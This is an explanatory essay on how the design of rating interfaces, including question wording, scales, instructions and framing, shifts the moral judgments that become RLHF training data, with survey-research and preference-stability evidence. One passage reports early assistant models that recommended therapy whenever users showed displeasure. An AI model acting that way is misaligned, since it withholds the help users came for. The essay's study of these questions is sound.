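# How the design of elicitation interfaces changes the moral judgments used to train AI

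## How do people's moral judgments become AI training data?

An elicitation interface is everything a person sees and does when giving a judgment: the question, the instructions, the answer options and their order, any default, and any information about how other people answered. Companies that build AI systems use these interfaces to collect judgments from raters (often called annotators in the research literature), who label, score or compare examples of a model's output. The judgments become training data, which makes the model behave more like the examples the raters preferred. Raters judge accuracy and style, but they also make many moral judgments, such as whether an answer could hurt someone, whether it respects the person asking, or whether a white lie is acceptable.

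Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question can change the answers. The design of an interface may likewise shift people's moral judgments, but this matters for AI only if the shift also changes the labels that a company stores and then the behavior of a model trained on them. Evidence that a design changes people's judgments therefore doesn't, by itself, show that it changes how a model behaves.

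The main method for turning people's judgments into AI behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments, then train the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is useful because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that measures how well the system is doing, and nobody knows how to write one for "helpful" or "decent". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern version to two independent proposals from 2011 for inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviors. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all of the leading laboratories use RLHF.

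### From a click to a changed model

In a hypothetical case, a user's father has dementia and keeps asking when his wife, who died two years ago, will be home. The user asks the model whether it is wrong to tell him she is out shopping. The model produces two candidate answers. Answer A calls the lie a kindness and suggests ways to phrase it. Answer B calls the lie disrespectful and suggests telling him the truth gently or steering the conversation toward memories of her.

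A rater opens the case on a labeling screen that has instructions, the two answers and a scale below them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the eight-point scale used in Anthropic's early RLHF work, which ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The scale has no midpoint, so the rater cannot call a tie. This rater thinks both answers have a point but leans slightly toward A, and clicks 4.

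In the Anthropic work, and in other projects that Lambert mentions, the developers reduced the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model. A 4, which marks a slight preference for A, and a 1, which marks a strong one, therefore become the same record: this prompt, A chosen, B rejected. The record also omits the rater's reason, which may have been that the rater puts mercy above honesty or simply that A was better written. A chosen response isn't necessarily good, since the rater only had to find it better than the one alternative on the screen.

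Next comes the reward model, usually a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects those scores to the recorded choices. Applied to the two answers here, the version in the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* becomes:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

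Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "beats". The reward model gives the answers scores of $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, in this case the chance $P$ that a rater picks $A$ over $B$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $A$ gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the stored choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. If another version of the screen had produced 60 votes for A, the gap would be about 0.4. The formula has no term for the rater, the instructions or the position of an answer on the page, so anything that pushed people toward A is included in A's score.

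That is harmless if the push is small or random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They find these assumptions plausible for many tasks, particularly where one answer is clearly better, but they worry about value-laden tasks, and the dementia case is one of those.

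The single score also has to represent several values at once. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) points out that a reward model can accurately predict which answer a judge will prefer without showing why. *Helpful or Safe?* examines what one set of labels contains by using different models to score 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by an AI judge. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on 45.2%, slightly below chance. The result depends on one safety scorer, which may be flawed, but the gap between 45% and 73% is hard to attribute to noise. "Chosen" in that dataset mostly meant "more helpful", so a model trained on it would inherit an unstated preference for helpfulness over safety.

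The last stage changes the model that users talk to. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model to raise the average value of this quantity, adapted from Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the model more for drifting from that copy, which makes it less likely to learn strange answers that happen to score well.

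Raters never see most of the answers that the reward model scores at this stage. Their judgments about a father with dementia may therefore affect what the model tells a parent about lying to a child. This generalization can produce behavior that presumably no rater wanted. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to training too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

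Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same labels without a separate reward model. It replaces $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so training directly makes A more probable relative to B, measured against the reference copy. A classifier needs only a label such as "harmful" or "acceptable" on a single text, and learns to predict that label for new texts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) gives the safety classifier Llama Guard as an example. Switching from PPO to DPO or to a classifier does not correct a label that the screen has already shifted.

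The human-feedback pipeline, the steps by which raters' judgments change a model's behavior, is also a business arrangement. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, often through specialist vendors. The buyer and vendor agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Companies also collect judgments inside their products by showing users two answers side by side or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though they do not always train on the results. AI judges have taken over some of the labeling, but outsiders do not know how much. Lambert writes that the interface itself is "more of an art than a science", with little research on the effects of subtle changes.

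### Between the question and the click

The standard account in survey methodology of how people answer questions has four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski set it out for attitude questions in 1988 and expanded it with Lance Rips in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000).

Comprehension means working out what the question is about. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) reports an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure that most people had no opinion of. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% of respondents favored the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. People apparently took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, the effect vanished once the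 wording explained the issue, which is encouraging for anyone who writes rater instructions. "Harmless" is a more familiar term than "Monetary Control Bill", but a rater asked which of the two dementia answers is more harmless still has to decide whether that means harmless to the father, to the user, or to the habit of telling the truth.

Retrieval is the step in which beliefs, feelings and memories come to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat it as a kind of sampling that overrepresents whatever is easiest to recall. A question about abortion as birth control may bring different beliefs to mind than a question about abortion when the mother's life is threatened. A rater who has just read five prompts about scams will probably have deception in mind when they reach the sixth prompt.

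In the judgment step, the person weighs this material and combines it, perhaps by something like averaging. Earlier questions can set the standard of comparison. Surveys have asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, and whether she should if she is married and wants no more children. Fewer people say yes to the second question when it follows the first. A plausible explanation is that not wanting another child looks like a weak reason next to a serious defect.

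People do two things when they respond, according to Effortmark's *Book review* of the 2000 volume. They map their judgment onto one of the available categories, and they edit it by deciding what to reveal. The rater who clicked 4 had to map their judgment onto the scale because it didn't include "both have a point". A rater who privately approves of the lie but expects the company to value honesty might edit their answer.

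These steps give a way to sort the parts of a labeling screen by the damage they could do.

| Part of the interface | In the dementia example | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Judge helpfulness only" | Comprehension: what "better" means. Judgment: which considerations count |
| Question | "Which is better?" or "Which is less harmful?" | Comprehension and retrieval: different words bring up different concerns |
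| Answer options | Eight points, no tie | Response: a balanced view has to land on one side |
| Order | Answer A on the left; an earlier case about fraud | Retrieval and judgment: what is fresh in mind, and what serves as the standard |
| Default | A rating already filled in | Response, and retrieval if the rater stops thinking early |
| Social information | "Most raters chose B" | Judgment, if the rater takes it as evidence; response, if the rater only wants to fit in |
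| Incentives | Pay per item, or a bonus for matching the majority | Retrieval: less time to think. Response: a reason to edit |

The theory behind the table's lower rows is weaker. Tourangeau and Rasinski were mainly concerned with how earlier questions affect later answers, so applying their steps to defaults, pay and other raters' votes is an inference. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concedes that this tradition neglected motivational and social sources of error, and recommends adding work on people who settle for a good-enough answer and on the survey as a conversation. The table also doesn't show the direction of an effect. An earlier question sometimes pulls later answers toward it and sometimes pushes them away, and Tourangeau and Rasinski acknowledge that such effects are hard to predict and do not always replicate, so each one has to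 be measured.

### A survey, or content moderation?

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF should meet the standards of survey research because, like a survey, it elicits, filters and aggregates people's judgments. They argue that it also resembles content moderation, the work of deciding what a platform permits, because it determines which outputs a model gives and which it suppresses. They focus on two stages where a company's own norms enter, when it chooses the raters and when it instructs them.

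They find that current pipelines, judged as surveys, fall short of established standards on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure), on defining the population, and on aggregating and interpreting the answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the method famous, shows why it matters whom the annotators represent. According to the course lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), about 40 pre-screened contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so the dataset grows quickly while the number of people behind it stays at about 40.

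The pipelines have a different fault when judged as content moderation, because their rules sit deep inside the system, where outsiders can hardly examine them. Such rules can even exclude moral concerns. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must leave out "any safety concerns, moral responsibility, or efforts to discourage harmful behavior". A rater who marked down the dementia answer for recommending lying, on the grounds that lying is wrong, would be breaking these rules.

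A survey researcher would see this kind of instruction as a leading question, while someone running a moderation team would see it as ordinary training and count a rater's departure from it as an error, whatever the merits of the rater's opinion. A company could fairly reply that it wants its policy applied consistently and never meant to run a poll. That defense works only if the company says so, and it fails if the company also presents the results as what people prefer. RLHF's reputation rests largely on that description. Booth had made the complaint more bluntly in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay for CNTR, a research center at Brown University, writing that it is not uncommon to screen raters for preferences the company likes and then tell them what their preferences should mean.

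Outsiders cannot easily establish how common that is. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's alignment-related technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward, and conclude that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited for anyone to meaningfully evaluate whose values a deployed system reflects. Their study can show only what that one company published. Lambert, who writes as a practitioner, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and knows of no open model, as of 2026, released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAI did publish its labeling instructions for InstructGPT, which remain a popular example of such documents. Even basic reliability figures are scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites a review of major RLHF papers in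 which most methodology sections gave no statistics on how often raters agreed with one another. Someone who noticed that a model was unusually accepting of kind lies would have no way to tell whether the raters approved of such lies, the guidelines told raters to favor them, or the interface had pushed many undecided raters toward one answer.

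## Do people hold settled moral judgments that an interface could record?

A rater who leans toward the kind lie in the dementia case may have settled views about honesty, may have formed an opinion while reading the two answers, or may have no opinion and click only because the screen requires it. Researchers have defended each of these accounts of how people answer questions, and the accounts differ on how redesigning the screen would affect the answers.

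According to the retrieval view, people already hold a judgment and simply report it when asked. The standard RLHF procedure assumes this. On this view, redesigning the interface should matter only if it makes people misread the question or removes the answer they want to give. Any other differences should be random errors. If two interfaces give different results, at least one of them measures badly, and a better interface would fix the problem.

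The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this literature, cite the preference reversals that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, in which people who pick A over B in a direct choice may still give B the higher number on a scale. If raters construct their preferences, a redesign should shift answers predictably toward whatever the new screen makes salient, and most strongly where considerations conflict. The answers still carry some information. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

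In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found little correlation between the answers that the same people gave at different times on several political issues, which suggested that many of them had no attitude to report. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. If raters' clicks are non-attitudes, they should change even when the screen stays the same, and a "don't know" button should remove many of them.

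A single click cannot show which account is right. In the notation of Ghafouri and colleagues, $\theta_a^x$ is rater $a$'s real preference on item $x$, which can be 1, 0 or $\varnothing$ (no preference). The company sees only $r_a(x,c)$, the rater's response under one condition $c$, which covers the wording, order, timing and instructions. To distinguish the accounts, someone has to collect several responses from the same person, some with $c$ held fixed and some with it changed. The accounts may also all be true, for different people or different questions.

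### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three that the researchers expected to be easy and three that they expected to divide people. To hide the repeats, the researchers switched the patients' left and right positions and reshuffled the list of features.

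The larger of the two experiments had 82 participants, and the analysis included the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterward. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

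The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a pair. Stability averaged over 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the hard ones, so people departed from their usual answer to a hard pair about one time in eight. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs. In the smaller experiment, which analyzed 19 people, only one pair really divided the participants, and stability on it was about 90%.

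These results make it unlikely that non-attitudes are the general rule. Someone who chose by tossing a coin twenty times would score about 59% on this measure. A few people scored about that low on a hard pair, but most scored far higher. The easy pairs also show that people can give stable answers without having stored them beforehand. Participants had never seen these invented patients before, so they must have worked out a verdict each time, presumably from stable priorities.

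The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients were in priority for the person choosing. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person put on each feature, then used the weights to give both patients a priority score. The closer the two scores, the more often the person switched answers, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the wavering on hard pairs, since one easy pair differed on all five features and was 99% stable. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of 8 seconds against 6.

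Both the construction view and the retrieval view can explain this result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose scores for two patients always differ by 1.8 will pick the favorite about 86% of the time. Such a person will sometimes switch, most often on close calls, even though their values never change. Some of the switches may also be responses to the reshuffled order. And because the screen had no way to record indifference, an indifferent person might have chosen either patient without changing their mind.

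In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed up with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and least often when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. The researchers argue that the changes are more than random noise because they vary with the difficulty of the choice, the number of features a person weighs and the time taken to answer. But random noise would also change more answers when the choice is close, which weakens that argument. Their stronger evidence is that many participants came to rely more, over the sessions, on the feature they considered most important. Random slips would not produce that trend, but fatigue might, as might a preference that was settling with practice. Keswani and colleagues say they cannot determine which from the choices alone.

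They also trained models to predict each participant's choices. Depending on the type of model, the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. This is limited evidence about trained models, because these were small predictors of kidney choices and any model will be less accurate for people who contradict themselves.

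### What a choice leaves out

A recorded choice also doesn't show how the person reached it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Each participant talked through three pairs, two of which came from the cases on which people had wavered in the ten-session study.

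Half of the participants treated features in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, when they thought the danger to the patient rose. Some counted only young dependents. Many previous models of moral choice use a weighted sum, so they would misdescribe all of these people. A neural reward model could in principle learn such thresholds, but it would have to infer them from choices that many rules could explain.

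Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had said that a patient's capacity to work should be irrelevant, then began using it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some participants said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. This may explain some of the instability in the surveys, because a person who imagines the missing details differently on different days can give different answers while holding the same values.

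Participants seem to form their judgments during the interviews, but an interview is also an elicitation interface, and being asked for reasons may have caused some of the changes. Stated reasons can also be wrong. In studies of choice blindness, people defend a choice they never made. The interviews do show that "A over B" can come from a firm rule, a last-minute tiebreaker or a decision the person immediately regrets. One participant chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

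### Conflicting scores in AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in people's ratings of AI prompts and answers. They used two public datasets that, unlike most preference datasets, happen to contain similar items scored by the same person.

One is PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 scored responses from conversations between 1,500 people and language models, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote their own opening prompts and scored answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. Participants then continued with the highest-scoring model and rated two of its answers at each later turn.

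The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). They concluded that inconsistency is routine among ordinary raters rather than a fault of a few bad ones.

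Many of the 136 pairs in the PRISM figure do not show troubling inconsistency. Only 65 involved identical responses, and only 44 involved the same prompt, response and model. In the 71 pairs where the responses differed, raters may have given different scores because of those differences.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strict cases by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four errors such as failing to read the response, and one real but unsettled view. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could fairly see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

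Very little of this evidence concerns morality. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and the like, and all 18 were classed as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, and none of them were classed that way. The classification also depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so the method itself partly creates the link between bland content and non-attitudes.

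PRISM has a model produce two answers per turn, and the two will sometimes be identical. Some of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as repeat ratings on different occasions may therefore come from a rater scoring identical answers side by side. Four of the nine PRISM examples they print include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some raters may have left a slider where it was.

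A different problem with the PluriHarms figure is that it counts some correct answers as inconsistencies. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged just three of those pairs to be equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was supposed to be worse. By the coding in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 reported inconsistencies are cases where raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

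The three equivalent pairs are the better test of whether wording alone changes a judgment. Across them, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to one request about a reactor and 0 to its equivalent. The first was for steps to override the reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second was for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

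| Pair judged equivalent | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Even here, the wording may not have caused the difference in scores. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so we can't know how much a rater's scores would have differed with identical wording. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable, since maximizing power output sounds more like a legitimate aim than ignoring alarms does. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 variants of each starting prompt at graded levels of harm, and kept at most two variants per starting prompt. If a similar pair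 came from the same starting prompt, its two members may have differed in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey as a further check, in which two of only 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content.

### Does the variation average out?

The obvious reply to all of this is that companies don't rely on one rater's single click. Suppose that a score is the sum of three parts:

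$$r_a(x,c) = v_x + b_{x,c} + e_a$$

Here $v_x$ is the typical judgment of the item, $b_{x,c}$ is the shift that the interface causes in every rater's answer, and $e_a$ is one rater's random error. Averaging over $n$ raters shrinks the random error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does not change $b_{x,c}$. With a hundred raters, the random error is about a tenth of what it is with one.

The app pair best supports the reply. More than a fifth of raters gave its two wordings very different scores, but the averages differed by only about one point. The reactor pair shows that the reply can fail, because its averages over 91 people still differed by 15 points. Whether that gap is a framing effect or a reasonable distinction depends on whether the two requests are equivalent.

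Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the variation isn't symmetric, so it won't cancel out. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't be enough, because a non-attitude has no underlying value to recover, while a constructed preference is informative as long as one keeps in mind the framing that produced it. Their distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences seems right, but the evidence for asymmetry is weaker.

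It rests on an inconsistency ratio for each rater $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as child safety or privacy:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores across prompts within the theme by the variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and average harshness was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more lenient, and that treating all raters alike therefore makes the labels more permissive.

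But this ratio measures how widely people spread their scores over different prompts, which differ in harm by design, not whether they contradict themselves. A rater who carefully separated mild child-safety prompts from severe ones would look less consistent on that theme than one who gave them all a 90. The correlation could therefore mean that harsh raters distinguish less between prompts. It gives no reason to think that instability causes leniency, or that the harsher raters are closer to the truth.

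The paper uses the same measure to claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips 11.3% of labels. Dropping any half of the raters would probably flip some labels, since so many of the prompts are borderline, and a comparison with a random half would show how many.

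Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks. The slow, wavering answers in the kidney study support this view. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's ratio, so a company could not screen for it at recruitment. They recommend repeating some items and rewording others to check the data.

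They did not train a reward model on filtered or reweighted labels, and they leave open whether doing so would help. A reward model learns from labels on thousands of items, so random errors may cancel out across items even when only one person rates each. For moral labels, the more worrying possibility is that an interface biases every rater in the same direction, because collecting more labels through it would not remove the bias.

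## How far does the wording of a question move a moral judgment?

Everyone who uses a labeling screen reads the same words, so a loaded question could create this kind of shared bias. Survey researchers test for this with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns people to different versions of the same question. If the versions ask for the same thing but the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

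### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg published the classic case in 1941. He asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but in the second only 54% would forbid them, according to Frankovic's CBS News article *Forbid Or Allow?*. The two answers seem to mean the same thing.

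Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own experiments with "forbid" and "allow" in the 1970s, and researchers in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand also tested the two verbs. The gap between the wordings appears on some questions and nearly disappears on others. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 32% of respondents said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said it should forbid them. But in an experiment in the same survey, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist and 34% would forbid it. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says double-digit gaps are the exception.

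Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. If so, the verb changes what people think about, and that changes the judgment itself. Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, attribute the difference to people who don't much care. These people won't endorse either forbidding or allowing something, so they say no to both questions and count as permissive when asked about forbidding but restrictive when asked about allowing. Hippler and Schwarz support this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Bregje Holleman argues in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* that both questions measure the underlying attitude equally well, but that the wording changes how people translate similar attitudes into "yes" or "no". Presumably it takes a stronger objection to say "yes, forbid it" than "no,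 don't allow it".

Suppose one version of a labeling screen asks whether a model should be allowed to recommend the kind lie to the father with dementia, and another asks whether the company should forbid it. If indifferent raters cause the gap between the answers, a "no view" button should shrink it. If Holleman is right, the button won't help much, but the wording also does less damage, because changing the verb only moves the cut-off between yes and no. Raters would still object most often to the worst cases under either wording. The main risks for a company would be mixing batches that used different verbs, or treating the percentage who say yes as the public's verdict.

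### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, often called the Asian disease problem. An unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs to fight it. Half of the participants read that program A will save 200 people, while program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half read that under program C 400 people will die, while program D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, but 72% chose A and only 22% chose C. People tended to choose the certain outcome when the question described gains and to gamble when it described losses.

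Researchers have repeated this experiment many times. As part of a larger meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 116 results from the unaltered problem and found an average effect of $d = 0.55$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original percentages convert to a $d$ of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the method, so the average effect is less than half as large as the original.

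Critics object that the two descriptions may not be equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. This dispute may not matter to a company that collects labels, since wording that leads readers to the wrong inference distorts a label as much as wording that triggers a fear of loss.

The effect also appears when the outcomes are certain. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found in 1996 that people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the choice was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. In RLHF, this kind of wording would often come from the model's answer rather than the question. If raters prefer a medical plan when the answer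 describes it by how many people survive, training could teach the model to describe plans that way.

### Changing the moral word

Interface designers also have to choose a moral term. In *Wording effects in moral judgments* (2010), O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether this choice affects people's judgments. Their 740 online participants read 15 short stories, including trolley cases, lies, a drunk driver who may or may not hit someone, consensual incest and disgusting table manners. After each story, they rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of these words, and half saw it with "morally" in front.

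Across all the stories, the average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation. O'Hara and colleagues found no wording effect for deception, moral luck, or a comparison of keeping a lost wallet with having sex in public. The effect was clearest for the disgusting acts, which averaged 4.00 for "wrong" and 3.41 for "forbidden". Adding "morally" lowered the average for those acts from 4.09 to 3.37. Perhaps people who found the behavior revolting hesitated to call it a moral failing.

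O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms, partly because none of the effects for disgusting or victimless acts moved an average across the midpoint of the scale. That is reassuring for psychologists who compare averages, but less so for a company that converts each rating to "acceptable" or "unacceptable", because individual ratings can cross the midpoint even when the average stays on one side. O'Hara and colleagues also acknowledge that their design may have understated the effects, because everyone judged a wide variety of acts in the same sequence of topics.

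The terms also differ in meaning. An act can be wrong without being blameworthy if the person couldn't have known better. "Impermissible" may bring the law to mind, so people may be less willing to apply it to breaking a promise to a friend, which most consider wrong but which is legal. "Would you do it?" differs even more from "Is it wrong?", since a person may approve of pulling the lever but doubt that they could bring themselves to do it.

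Moral judgments can change depending on whether the person in a story is "you" or someone else. In one dilemma, a traveler can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich asked people whether the traveler was morally obligated to shoot, in a study reviewed in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014). Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the traveler was "you" and 53% when the traveler was "Jim". Philosophers showed the reverse pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because people know a lot about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. Either way, a change of wording can push two groups of raters in opposite directions, and the overall average would hide most of the change.

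### "Mostly stable" or "unreliable"?

Philosophers care about these experiments because some of them, called moral intuitionists, hold that certain moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make such judgments too unreliable to be justified this way. Demaree-Cotton replied by estimating how many judgments a frame changes. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another, she infers that the frame would change the answers of 70 people in 100. The average over 30 statistically significant effects was about 20 in 100. That leaves about 80% of judgments unchanged, which she is inclined to think is reliable enough.

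McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues gathered 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description with a negative one. In the experiments that showed each version to a different group, the average effect was $d = 0.50$, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. They conclude that moral judgments are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests.

The two main figures turn out to be almost the same size. Suppose that raters' impressions of how harmful an answer is follow a bell curve, and that each rater clicks "harmful" if their impression is above some cut-off. A gentler wording with an effect of $d$ moves the whole curve down by $d$ standard deviations. If a share $p$ of raters clicks "harmful" under the first wording, the share under the gentler one is:

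$$p' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d\big)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. An example of a close case is an answer that half of raters call harmful, and an example of a clear case is one that 95% call harmful.

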